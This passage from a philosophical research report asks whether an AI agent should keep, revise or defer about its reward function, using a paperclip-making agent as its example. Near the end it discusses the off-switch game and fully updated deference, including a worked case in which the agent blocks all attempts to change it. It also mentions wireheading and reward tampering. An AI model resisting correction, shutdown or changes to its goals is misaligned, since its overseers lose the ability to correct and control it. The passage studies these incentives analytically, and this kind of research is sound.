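Keeping A always beats adopting B, and it beats the constant function as long as α is above 0.10, so even a small weight on the present function is enough protection in this example. But this depends on the units: if B gave ten points per cake, the successor would score 800, and the agent should keep A only if α were above about 0.999. The weights mean very little until the agent has put the functions on a common scale.

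The agent must decide where zero lies on each successor's scale, as well as choose a common unit, because different choices bring different successors into existence. Adding 5 to every score of the successor with B would raise the value of adopting B and leave the value of keeping A unchanged. Pettigrew's solution relies on people's ability to compare the strength of their desires. Aneri might judge that the value to her of being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream has changed by an amount equal to the difference that having chocolate instead of vanilla used to make. Two suitable comparisons of this kind would fix both the unit and the zero. An agent could not make these comparisons if its desires had no strength beyond what its choices reveal.

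### Who sets the weights

In Pettigrew's account, the present self makes the decision and sets the weights. He considers several possible rules of rationality for setting them and rejects nearly all of them. The few constraints he accepts are closer to moral requirements. An agent would therefore seem to break no rule of rationality if it gave all the weight to its present function, or if it gave most of the weight to the function that would replace it. If the paperclip agent used A to choose the weights, it would choose weights that led it to keep A.

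Equal weights would be less partial and would make the agent's judgements more stable over time, since every self would use the same average of all the selves' utilities. But the present self would lose influence as the number of selves grows. If the agent expects ten successors, its present function has a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. This is below the 0.10 needed to keep A, so the agent would again choose the constant function.

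Pettigrew does not think rationality requires equal weights. He argues that this requirement would alienate some selves from their own decisions, because they would have to act on values they don't share. He proposes giving more weight to selves with whom we are more closely connected, for instance because we share their memories or values. This proposal draws on Parfit, who argued that psychological connectedness, the overlap between the mental lives of two selves, matters more in survival than being the same person.

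Measuring connectedness by shared values would give the paperclip agent a reason to keep its function. A successor with B shares none of the agent's values, so it would get no weight, and adopting B would be worth only the 0.05 it scores by A. But this brings back scoring by the current function, since the agent weights each successor by its resemblance to the agent as it is now, and an agent with B would use the same rule to keep B.

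### Swapping the labels

No neutral ranking can give an agent the kind of reason it wants for keeping its own reward function. The argument below for this claim is original to this report.

Suppose a successor with reward function A would make 90 clips and 5 cakes, while a successor with reward function B would make 5 clips and 90 cakes. A judge receives a list of the functions and what each successor would make, but doesn't know which function the agent has. The judge is neutral in the sense that renaming things on the list changes nothing in the verdict except the names.

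If we swap the words "clip" and "cake" throughout the list, and also the names A and B, the list stays the same. The function called A still counts clips and its successor still makes 90 clips and 5 cakes, and the same holds for B with cakes. The judge must therefore give the same verdict as before. But if the judge ranked A above B before the swap, neutrality requires it to rank B above A afterward. It can't rank each above the other, so it must call a tie.

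In symbols, let S be the list, r(S) the judge's ranking, and σ an exchange of labels. Neutrality means that r(σS) = σr(S). If σS = S and σ exchanges A with B, then r(S) = σr(S), so r(S) cannot place either function above the other.

In the original example, the successors make 90 clips and 80 cakes, so the list is not symmetrical and a neutral judge could rank A first. But the judge would have to base this on some feature of A, such as the larger output, and an agent with B would then have the same reason to switch to A. A neutral ranking may happen to favour the function an agent already has, but it can't do so *because* the agent has it.

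This conclusion is close to a tautology, since the list doesn't include which function the agent has. It is useful because it shows that anyone who wants to defend the original function must add that fact to the list and explain why it should count.

### Whether already having a function is a reason to keep it

The rule "keep whichever reward function you have" is neutral between functions in a weaker sense, because it doesn't name any of them. An agent following it would keep A if it had A and B if it had B. The agent would still need a reason to follow the rule.

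One possible reason to keep the current function is that switching takes time. If changing functions shut the workshop down for a tenth of the time, the successor with B in the symmetrical example would make 81 cakes instead of 90. A neutral judge who had ranked the functions equally could now put A first. An agent with B would likewise have a reason to stay with B. However, this reason is only as strong as the loss from switching is large. If the successor with B could make 120 cakes without the interruption, it would still make 108 with it, and the judge might well recommend the switch.

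Existing plans work in a similar way. The agent may own machines that make only clips, or have customers waiting for clips. But these are part of why a successor with A would make as many as 90 clips, so the forecast already includes them. To count them again, the agent would have to think that finishing a plan matters apart from what the plan produces. Function A doesn't support that idea, since it counts only clips.

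The drawbacks of switching also give the agent a reason to keep whichever function it has now, which may not be the original. If a programmer replaces A with B, they become a reason to keep B.

Pettigrew gives a reason that could favour the original function even after the agent has lost it. In his example, Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to put Roshni's mother through school, and later set aside her own interests to give Roshni a good education. She hoped Roshni would go to university. Her grandmother has since died, and Roshni is undecided about going. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable for Roshni to give her grandmother's wishes some weight.

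He then applies this to a single life. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, and she studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics, which her work at school earned her a place to do. Pettigrew argues that Blandine may give her past selves' values some weight, because she now benefits from their sacrifices, as Roshni benefits from her grandmother's. He goes on to argue that a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves is *obliged* to give those selves' values some weight. He disagrees with philosophers who think that past desires should count for nothing. Brandt, for instance, found it strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago.

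If he is right, a paperclip agent that now has B might still have some obligation to A. This could happen if the earlier agent passed up chances to make clips in order to save wire, and its successor sold the wire to buy flour. The rule would apply equally to an agent that had started with B, so it doesn't favour paperclips as such.

But this gives the original function only some weight, and how much depends on how sacrifices translate into obligations. It would give no weight to a function if no earlier self had sacrificed anything for it. It also assumes that the agent cares about repaying sacrifices. Blandine may already care about fairness, but if an agent values only cakes, its own function gives it no reason to repay anyone, so this argument won't persuade it unless some obligations apply to agents whatever they value.

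### When the standard can also change

Any standard that the agent uses to compare reward functions raises the question of why it should use that one. Higher-order preferences don't settle this, because they often change together with the preferences they are about. Pettigrew imagines someone who doesn't want children and is content not to want them, but who, after becoming a parent, would want children and be content to want them. This person's third-order preferences could change in the same way. He also asks which values we should use to judge whether reflection improves values that were already rational, since the old and new values may give different answers.

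The agent might start with one function, find which function is best according to it, then repeat the step with that function until the answer stopped changing. In the paperclip example, this procedure ends at whichever of A or B it starts from. It finds a function that is best by its own standard, but the starting point determines which one.

Engineers face a practical version of this regress. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, produces many versions of a coding agent and ranks them by score on a fixed benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that systems with a fixed criterion can reach the top of the benchmark, inherit a judge's biases, or learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. It describes a system that searches for better evaluators as well as better agents, but a new evaluator must first pass a check against a ground truth that doesn't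 depend on any evaluator. This guards against the drift that researchers have observed in models that train on their own judgements.

The design lets one criterion change by keeping another fixed. This is sensible when there is a ground truth to check against, such as whether a piece of code does what it should. The paperclip agent has no comparable ground truth about whether clips are better than cakes, unless some goals really are better than others.

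*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly holds that people must be able to test standards of behaviour independently of the rule the system is revising, and must distinguish authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift. Both requirements help human overseers because they have standards of their own. But for the agent, the overseers' approval is one more standard that it could accept or reject.

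*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) examines whether the criterion that authorises a change remains separate from what it changes, and whether that criterion can itself be changed. It finds that a changed criterion can only be evaluated relative to some criterion in use before, during or after the change. It also notes that designers or a fixed higher criterion generally control changes to a system's reward function today. Such changes therefore don't show that a system has revised its own standard.

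*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that self-modification must always leave something unchanged, because otherwise nothing would make the result a modified version of the same system. In Perrier's model, an operator U updates the system, an operator D distinguishes its parts, and R is the system's description of itself, built from those distinctions. Updates leave the distinctions intact if applying U and D in either order gives the same result, and [U, D] = UD − DU measures any difference the order makes. Perrier proves that [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D], so a change in how the system distinguishes its parts will usually change its self-description too.

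Perrier concludes that a system able to modify everything about itself would have no unconditional identity, and that its values could become uncertain. Existing systems can't modify themselves this completely. Perrier says that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of the structure used for evaluation stays fixed.

The conclusion seems too strong, because a system can change every part of itself while something about it stays fixed. Suppose a system has four parts in two pairs, and its updates mix the parts within each pair but never between pairs. Every part changes, so the system can meet Perrier's definition of strong self-modification, yet the division into pairs stays the same. An agent that could edit every line of its code might also leave one standard unchanged and judge all its other changes by it. That standard could be A, B, or any other standard that implies the agent should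 keep it.

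## Whether reasons could show a final goal to be mistaken

The paperclip agent can check its forecasts against what happens, but it has found no way to check whether clips are worth making. Many philosophers think argument can sometimes settle whether a goal is worth pursuing. If they are right, the agent might conclude through reasoning that function A, which counts clips, is a mistake, or that it should keep A.

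Whether there is any fact about which final goal is better is a separate question from whether an agent that learned this fact would change its goal because of it. The agent might know that clips are worthless and still make them. It might also give up clips even if there were no such fact, because someone built it to respond to clever arguments.

### The finality argument

Omohundro, Bostrom and others conclude that a rational agent will never change its final goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls their reasoning the *finality argument* and gives two versions of it. The first is the familiar argument for goal preservation, that changing a goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it. The second is that only a higher-ranking goal could justify changing the final goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher.

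The first version depends on what a change would lead to. The second doesn't seem to, but its conclusion is too strong. When a supplier offered wire only to agents that cared about cakes, A itself gave the paperclip agent a good reason to change A. The second version shows at most that an agent has no higher standard by which to condemn its final goal.

Totschnig wants to show that an agent could condemn its final goal. He uses "autonomous" in Kant's sense, for an agent that can "give oneself the law" and so decides what its own goal will be. Engineers use the word differently, for example for a car that drives without help. Totschnig argues that a machine could in principle be autonomous in Kant's sense, though perhaps not today.

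Totschnig begins with two objections to the finality argument that he considers inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest goals, so machines might too. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with competing drives, and that someone who gives up politics for family life never had a single final goal. The second is that an intelligent agent would surely see that turning the universe into office supplies is absurd. Defenders reply that this assumes a machine would share human sensibilities. Totschnig grants that both replies have some force.

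### What an agent could learn about its goal

His main objection is that a goal depends on the agent's understanding of the world for both its meaning and its validity, so the finality argument is wrong to separate an agent's beliefs from its ultimate wants.

Totschnig illustrates the point about meaning with a question from Petersen. Is something shaped like a paperclip still a paperclip if the agent has used up all the paper and all the people? An agent that decides it isn't will stop well short of converting the universe. Petersen thought that designers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms also rest on theories that may turn out to be wrong. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If someone gave us a goal phrased in terms of phlogiston, we would have to decide whether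 to give it up as unachievable or work out what that person would have wanted if they had known better.

A discovery that forces an agent to restate its goal in new concepts doesn't always show that the goal was mistaken. An agent told to collect phlogiston does learn something damaging about its goal when it discovers that phlogiston doesn't exist. The paperclip agent that decides unusable clips don't count has only settled what its goal covers, and has learned nothing that counts against making paperclips. Totschnig thinks that reinterpreting a goal amounts in practice to choosing it, because nobody could predict how a superhuman learner would read the original words. But the fact that we can't predict the agent's interpretation doesn't give the agent a reason to reject A.

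Totschnig argues that a general AI would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Because it would understand what goals are, it would know that an agent ought to pursue a goal only because the goal serves some higher value, and that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot". He cites an earlier paper in which he considered four possible sources of value: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He concluded there that on all four accounts we should expect a general AI to change its original goal.

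This describes many human goals well. Someone who runs to stay healthy has a reason to stop if they learn that running is ruining their knees. But running is a means to health here, and Omohundro and Bostrom are talking about final goals. They can deny that a final goal needs a higher value to justify it. If Totschnig insists that it does, they can ask what justifies the higher value. And if values come from the agent's own will, it is hard to see why the agent couldn't will that there be paperclips.

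The word "moot" also blurs the difference between having no justification and having no effect. A program that always picks the action with the highest score under A will go on doing so whether or not anything justifies A. Totschnig's conclusion holds only for an agent whose motives depend on its judgements about validity. People are partly like this, and perhaps someone could build a machine that was, but understanding validity would not by itself give a machine such motives.

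A computer scientist who published a commentary on the paper agrees that we will probably build machines that change their utility functions, but for other reasons. The finality argument assumes an agent that reasons perfectly. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so any real agent may take an action that changes its utility function without foreseeing the change. An agent short of time may also settle for an action that scores well enough instead of looking for the best one. A goal could plausibly change through such mistakes and shortcuts, but in neither case does the agent discover that anything was wrong with the old goal.

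The commentator also argues that an agent with a fixed utility function might still count as fully autonomous. An agent whose highest aim was to serve humanity, and which made paperclips as a lower aim, would stop making them when there were enough. Most people watching it would probably call it autonomous, but making paperclips would never have been its final goal.

### Stepping back from a task

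Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue from the nature of intelligence that a machine could revise its goals. They distinguish *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal, from *general intelligence*, the kind people have, which also includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

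Müller and Cannon criticise a standard argument that AI threatens human survival. It rests on the assumptions that a superintelligent AI would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first assumption requires general intelligence, whereas the second is true only of instrumental intelligence. They imagine a vastly improved program for playing Go. According to the standard argument, the program might realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, yet it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a program that can reason about so much outside the game would not also reason about ethics.

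Häggström's reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates whether a superintelligent program could consider a thought from whether it would come to believe it. The program could certainly consider any thought that we can. But intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese, so the program will conclude that killing everyone is bad only if this is true. Häggström suggests that for an agent that cares only about Go, "bad" just means winning fewer games, in which case the claim that killing everyone is bad is false.

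This suggestion is unconvincing, because a program that understood English would know that people who call murder bad are not talking about Go. Häggström then considers definitions that don't mention the program's goal. Suppose "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, or reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. Then the program could agree that killing everyone is bad and not be deterred, because its goal is to win. This reply is much better, because it allows that there may be a fact about what is bad and denies only that the fact would change what the program does.

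Müller and Cannon can point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't likewise see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an agent that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal must have been to make clips until it found something worthier. But one could say this about any change of goal once it has happened, so it doesn't help us predict which agents will change. Häggström later concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what he is defending.

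### Knowing what is right and doing it

Häggström sets out three assumptions that together would lead any sufficiently intelligent agent to give up paperclips for ethical reasons:

- *Moral realism*: there are objective moral truths.
- *Moral cognitivism*, as he uses the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- *Moral internalism*: any such agent that knows them must act on them.

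He calls the combination of moral realism and internalism the Moral Realism Tall Order. If both are true, there are moral facts, and an agent that recognized them would be motivated by them. He doubts that the combination is true but thinks we should give it some probability.

Even if all three were true, they would not justify keeping a reward function just because it was the original one. Agents that began with A and B would both end up with whatever goal was morally required, and neither could assume that this was the goal it already had. If the required goal were making clips, the agent with A could keep its function, but the agent with B would have to switch.

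Internalism may also be weaker than it looks. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are, for instance, practically rational or psychologically normal. Dung grants his opponents the strongest version, that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.

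The usual counterexample is an *amoralist*, who might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice but feel no pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist but deny that they make sincere moral judgements. An amoralist who says "you ought to keep promises" may only mean that others call this right. Dung points out that if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could likewise deny that it had made a genuine moral judgement, though this would not make it any less dangerous.

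A defender of Müller and Cannon might answer that such a machine would lack an ability that people have, and so would not be superintelligent. Dung thinks that whatever amoralists lack is independent of their intelligence, which seems right if what they lack is a motive. Refusing to call the machine superintelligent would also not change how it behaves.

He also responds to the observation that people change their goals. He suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Or intelligence and final goals may be linked in humans but not in machines, because designers can train a system to pursue almost any reward function, however pointless. Dung mentions game-playing systems that learned to collect rewards by moving in circles indefinitely.

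The strongest remaining case for a link between intelligence and final goals is empirical. Dung reports that Railton has suggested that learning to respond to a situation's ethical features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, systems that become generally intelligent may usually acquire moral abilities as well. Dung replies that moral abilities are not final goals, so establishing the link would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to learn certain skills. He leaves open whether designers could train all of a superintelligence's abilities no matter which reward function they used.

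### Whether reason can criticise a basic desire

Hume held that we can call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, such as the belief that its object exists, or when it leads us to choose means that won't work. A desire for phlogiston is unreasonable on the first ground because phlogiston doesn't exist, but a desire for paperclips isn't, as long as paperclips can exist.

Modern Humeans add some requirements about how desires fit together. *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) describes a version in which an intrinsic desire (a desire for something for its own sake) escapes criticism if it is suitably general and belongs to a maximally unified and coherent set. These requirements matter for people, who want many things that conflict. They have little effect on the paperclip agent, whose only desire is very general, and B would meet them equally well. A Humean would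 therefore tell the agent that there is nothing wrong with A or B, and that no further fact makes either better. Humean criticism has the advantage that it can usually motivate the agent, because it starts from what the agent already wants.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to show that reason constrains desires more than this. Different people could have equally coherent desires for very different things, which made those desires seem arbitrary. He therefore added that a desire is immune to criticism only if everyone with fully rational desires would share it. This requires agreement among all possible rational beings, presumably including the paperclip agent. If all actual people wanted only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, because there could have been people who wanted something else.

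Smith now thinks that his argument for this failed. He imagines two excellent moral philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could agree to. To say which of them reasoned badly, we would need to know which premises were credible. But we can't identify them by asking which lead to the truth about what is desirable, because on Smith's theory that truth consists in what ideal reasoners would agree on. Smith had tried to exclude bad reasoners by their arrogance or group-think, but he admits that he could not define either without assuming the answer. An agent with A and an agent with B could be in the same position as the two philosophers.

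### What every good agent would want

Smith's revised view starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite, for example, is a better parasite the more successfully it feeds off its host. Agents act on their beliefs about how to get what they want, so we can rank them by how well they do this. Ideal agents, who rank highest, do what they have most reason to do, and do it robustly, meaning that they would still do it if circumstances were different.

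Smith argues that an ideal Humean agent would be fragile. If its present desires conflicted with its later ones, it might damage its future self's ability to act. Other agents might also interfere with it, unless their desires happened to fit with its own, it could dominate them, or it never met them. Agents would be more robust if they all also wanted everyone to have the capacity to learn how to satisfy their desires and to satisfy them, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity. Smith concludes that an agent without these two desires is open to criticism whatever else it wants.

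The paperclip agent, which cares only about clips, would fail this test. If H is the desire that everyone have these capacities and N is the desire not to interfere, the agent ought to replace A with something like A + H + N, which would stop it from turning people into paperclips. An agent with B ought to adopt B + H + N. Both revised functions pass, and Smith does not rank them, since he now accepts that our other desires are arbitrary. He welcomes this because it leaves each of us free to decide how to live. He also allows that ideal agents may live very differently at earlier and later times, so his view does not require an agent to keep counting clips.

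His view may also limit what an agent can do to keep its function. Suppose the agent knows that its successor will have B, and it could burn the flour tonight to save space for wire. Burning it would normally be wrong, because the desire not to interfere covers one's own future self. It is less clear whether it would be wrong to prevent the change to B. If the agent did that, no successor would ever want cakes, so the agent would not be interfering with anyone who did.

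Smith relies on self-control to explain why an ideal agent that accepted his argument would act on it. If such an agent believes it has most reason to do something but doesn't want to do it most, it can bring itself to want it. He gives the deliberately simple example of someone who pinches himself whenever he is about to act irrationally. The original paperclip agent lacks this capacity unless somebody built it in, and under A it would have no reason to acquire one that might reduce the number of clips. Smith also claims here only that his conception of an ideal agent is better than the Humean one, and leaves the argument that it is the best available for another occasion.

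### Reasons that depend on the agent's standpoint

Sharon Street, who calls herself a Humean constructivist, thinks that an agent's reasons depend on its point of view. On her account, something is a reason for you if your judgement that it is a reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons. An agent can therefore make many mistakes about its reasons. If the paperclip agent valued honest dealing as well as clips, it might discover that its plans to cheat a supplier didn't survive scrutiny. But if it values only clips, nothing in its standpoint could count against valuing them. Street accepts the similar conclusion that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued only the suffering of others, would have reason to torture people.

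Of the positions considered here, Street's gives the agent the strongest support for its own function. If the agent has A, its reasons come from A, not B. There is a fact about what it should pursue, and that fact is likely to move the agent because it depends on what the agent already values. But an agent with B has the same support for B, so Street's account favours A over an equally coherent rival only for an agent that has A.

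This support may also not last. Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasure and pain except on future Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over slight discomfort on any other day. Parfit thought the man was irrational, but Street defended him in a 2009 paper. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts, Street distinguishes two ways of understanding the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having booked an agonising operation for that Tuesday, so his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict.

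The paperclip agent is in a similar position if a programmer replaces A with B. On Street's view there are no reasons apart from a standpoint, so neither the earlier self that protects A nor the later self that protects B has made an error that the other could point out. The judgement that A is the function to keep could therefore stop being true when the programmer makes the change, even if the agent has learned nothing new about clips or cakes.

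### Standards that survive their own scrutiny

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard finds in Hume a test for whether a way of judging deserves its authority. We judge it by its own standards and see whether it passes. Hume thought that our moral sense passed, because we approve of it when we consider where it comes from, but that abstract reasoning failed, because it leads us to doubt everything, including reasoning itself.

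This test excludes very few reward functions. A, B and the constant function would usually pass, and the test can't rank the functions that pass. A failed in the trade with the supplier only because of what the supplier wanted, which gives the agent no evidence about whether clips are worth making.

Korsgaard's own view, which owes more to Kant, goes further. She argues that we can step back from any impulse and ask whether to treat it as a reason. We answer by appealing to descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as being a parent or a citizen, but we can question those too. She thinks the questioning ends only with our identity as beings who need reasons in order to act, because that need is why the other identities matter to us. She concludes that anyone who values anything must value this "humanity" in themselves and, by a further argument, in everyone else.

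G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso might reflect on his code of strength and honour and wholeheartedly endorse it. Korsgaard replied that the code does obligate him, but that if he kept reflecting he would find that he ought to give it up. If she is right, the paperclip agent would also find limits on what it may do to make clips. As with Smith's two desires, though, an agent that makes cakes could respect the same limits, and Korsgaard's argument would give neither agent a reason to prefer its own product.

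The argument also may not apply to the paperclip agent, because it is about beings who can't act on an impulse until they have endorsed it. An agent that can describe its reward function as one of many can ask whether to endorse it, but if it simply takes the action that scores highest, it can act without an answer. In 2006 David Enoch raised a related objection to attempts to derive reasons from the nature of agency. He argued that even if being an agent commits us to certain values, someone could ask why they should be an agent rather than something very similar that lacks those commitments. A machine built to maximise A might already be something of that kind.

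Häggström, developing a comment by Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths could end. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a path could end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, every path ends in the same place. He also considers the possibility that there are a limited number of end points, and that where an agent ends depends on where it began. Smith's and Korsgaard's arguments fit this possibility if they succeed and the agent is moved by them. An agent that started with A and changed only what those arguments required would probably still end up making paperclips, but would take more care over whom it harmed.

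## Treating the reward function as evidence about what to value

An agent that takes its reward function as the definition of what to pursue has no way to ask whether that function is right. Designers could instead build an agent that assumes some reward function is correct, treats the one they gave it as evidence about which one that is, and is ready to give up the one it has. This agent could ask whether its current function is correct without using that function as the standard.

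### An agent that is unsure which function is correct

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described the basic design, a *value learner*. This agent is uncertain which utility function is the right one and updates on evidence about it. It uses two sets of probabilities. P(h | a) is the chance that action a will lead to the complete history h, meaning everything the agent will have done and observed by some final date. P(U | h) is the chance that U is the correct utility function if h is what happens. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

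V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The agent therefore scores each possible future by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighting each by how likely it would seem to be correct at the end of that future. The average is meaningful only if the candidates share a scale, which the designers have to supply.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum commentary on Dewey's paper, uses a delivery drone to explain why an agent must weight possible reward functions by what it will know at the end of each possible future. The drone has a sandwich for a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can find out which. Suppose delivering to the right address scores 1 and finding out subtracts 0.05. If the drone keeps its present weights of one half for each address, either delivery scores 0.5 whatever it learns, so finding out only lowers its score to 0.45. If it uses the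 weights it will have after finding out, it expects to score 0.95.

The hedonistic agent also scores the future by a function it will have later, and it ends up installing a constant function. The value learner avoids this because installing a function doesn't make it correct. Only observations that count as evidence under P(U | h) can do that, and if the designers gave the constant function no probability, the agent gains nothing by typing a command that installs it.

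The commentary also points out that the inner sum in Dewey's formula, U\*(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h), is itself a function from histories to numbers. The value learner is therefore an ordinary agent with the fixed utility function U\*, and the reasoning behind the 2016 theorem about realistic agents applies to it. The learner may give up A readily, but it will want to keep the rule it uses to decide whether to do so.

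No real agent can examine every complete history, so it has to approximate, for example by looking only N steps ahead. Such an agent will want its successor to look N − 1 steps ahead, and the one after that N − 2, so that they all care about the same stretch of time. According to the commentary, many simple approximations are "sticky" in this way, meaning that an agent using one regards a planned change in what it values as undesirable drift.

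### What a designer's choice of function reveals

Dewey's formula needs some rule for P(U | h). Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose one for the case where the evidence is a reward function that somebody wrote down. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. Let w̃ be the function the designer chose, w\* the true one and M̃ the training environment. Then

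P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*(ξ)])

where ξ is the behaviour of an agent that optimises w̃ in M̃, and w\*(ξ) is the score of that behaviour by the true function. The number β measures how good the designer is at the job, and at 0 the choice is random. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability for each candidate w\* is proportional to this likelihood times its prior probability, the one it gave the candidate before seeing the designer's choice.

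Suppose the paperclip agent's designer chose A over B. Using the earlier workshop figures, a designer who wanted clips would get 0.90 from A and 0.05 from B, while one who wanted cakes would get 0 from A and 0.80 from B. With β at 1, the first designer chooses A with probability e^0.90 / (e^0.90 + e^0.05), or 0.70, and the second chooses it with probability 0.31. If the agent initially considered the two goals equally likely, it should now assign a probability of 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.31), or about 0.69, to the designer having wanted clips. With a more reliable designer (β = 5), this probability rises to 0.98.

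The training environment limits what an agent can infer from the designer's choice of reward function A. Suppose another function, A′, also counts clips but subtracts heavily for poisoning a river. If the training workshop has no river nearby, a designer who wanted A′ would have been just as happy with A, so the choice of A is no evidence against A′. If the agent later moves to a workshop on a riverbank, it should take seriously the possibility that the designer wanted A′.

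Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target. The designer's reward function scored dirt above grass and left out lava, because the training map had none, but lava covered 5% of the test map. Robots that took the function literally often drove into the lava. Robots that treated it as evidence mostly avoided the lava, even when the designer had given them no label for it. They did worse when their only information about the terrain came from a classifier trained without lava.

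These robots planned for the worst candidate in a sample of reward functions. They didn't maximise an average of the candidates, because that is equivalent to maximising a single function and makes no use of the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They add that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true function or a reasonable approximation of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise models the true reward function as a random variable that the agent doesn't know, but its agent maximises the designer's approximation.

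### Reward signals as observations

An agent can also treat the reward signal it receives as evidence. In reinforcement learning, an agent both learns from reward and aims at it. de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that these two roles are separate in people and animals. The taste of sugar is simple and innate enough to learn from, but few of us think that such signals are all we want. He proposes that reward signals are evidence of a hidden quantity, *basic value*, just as signals from the retina are evidence of how far away something is. The agent uses reward signals to update its estimate of basic value, which is distinct from the signals themselves.

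In his formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each event, and the agent updates its beliefs about θ after every signal. Its estimates converge on the truth if its model is well specified and the signals are not systematically misleading. If θ corresponds to healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the estimates won't converge on the truth.

Treating rewards as evidence deals with a problem that goal preservation left open, in which the chess agent kept its reward function but tampered with the chessboard program. An agent that took rewards as evidence would know that its tampering had caused its perfect scores, and would discount them as it would an optical illusion whose source it understood.

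### When the agent has learned enough

Inverse reward design left the paperclip agent fairly confident of A, with probabilities of roughly 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. It can lock in A now or stay open, letting people tell it which function is correct and change the agent accordingly. Suppose staying open takes time in which the agent could have made ten clips or cakes.

| Option | If A is correct | If B is correct | Expected score at 0.7 and 0.3 |
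|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Stay open | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The agent should stay open until the probability of A passes 0.875, after which locking in is better. Once it is certain of A, only the first column matters, and locking in yields 0.90, compared with 0.80 for staying open.

*The Off-Switch Game* studies the same incentive. A robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action that a person then approves or vetoes. If the person vetoes exactly the actions that would make them worse off, proposing is at least as good for the robot as the alternatives, and better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the person. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how this advantage shrinks, using a robot that might book Alice an expensive hotel. If the robot thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, booking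 outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. In the second case, the robot should book without asking if it thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer will misrepresent what she wants.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the robot can learn only from the person at the switch, and calls this an important limitation. The paperclip agent may have other sources of information. It could block all attempts to change it, study people until it knew which function was correct, and then lock that one in. If the study reduces its output by only two clips or cakes, this plan is worth 0.88 if A is correct and 0.78 if B is, or 0.85 on average. That is more than it would get by staying open to change, so it would prefer the plan even while it is still uncertain. Researchers at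 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that defers only because people know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned what they know, and if it expects this to happen, it has a reason to resist them now.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has championed these designs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objected that the problem seems to require an agent that is certain of a very bad function, which could happen only if its prior had ruled out the correct one. He argued that an agent with a broad prior would keep asking permission and acting cautiously, and that if the prior excluded the correct function but included one that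 differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they wanted.

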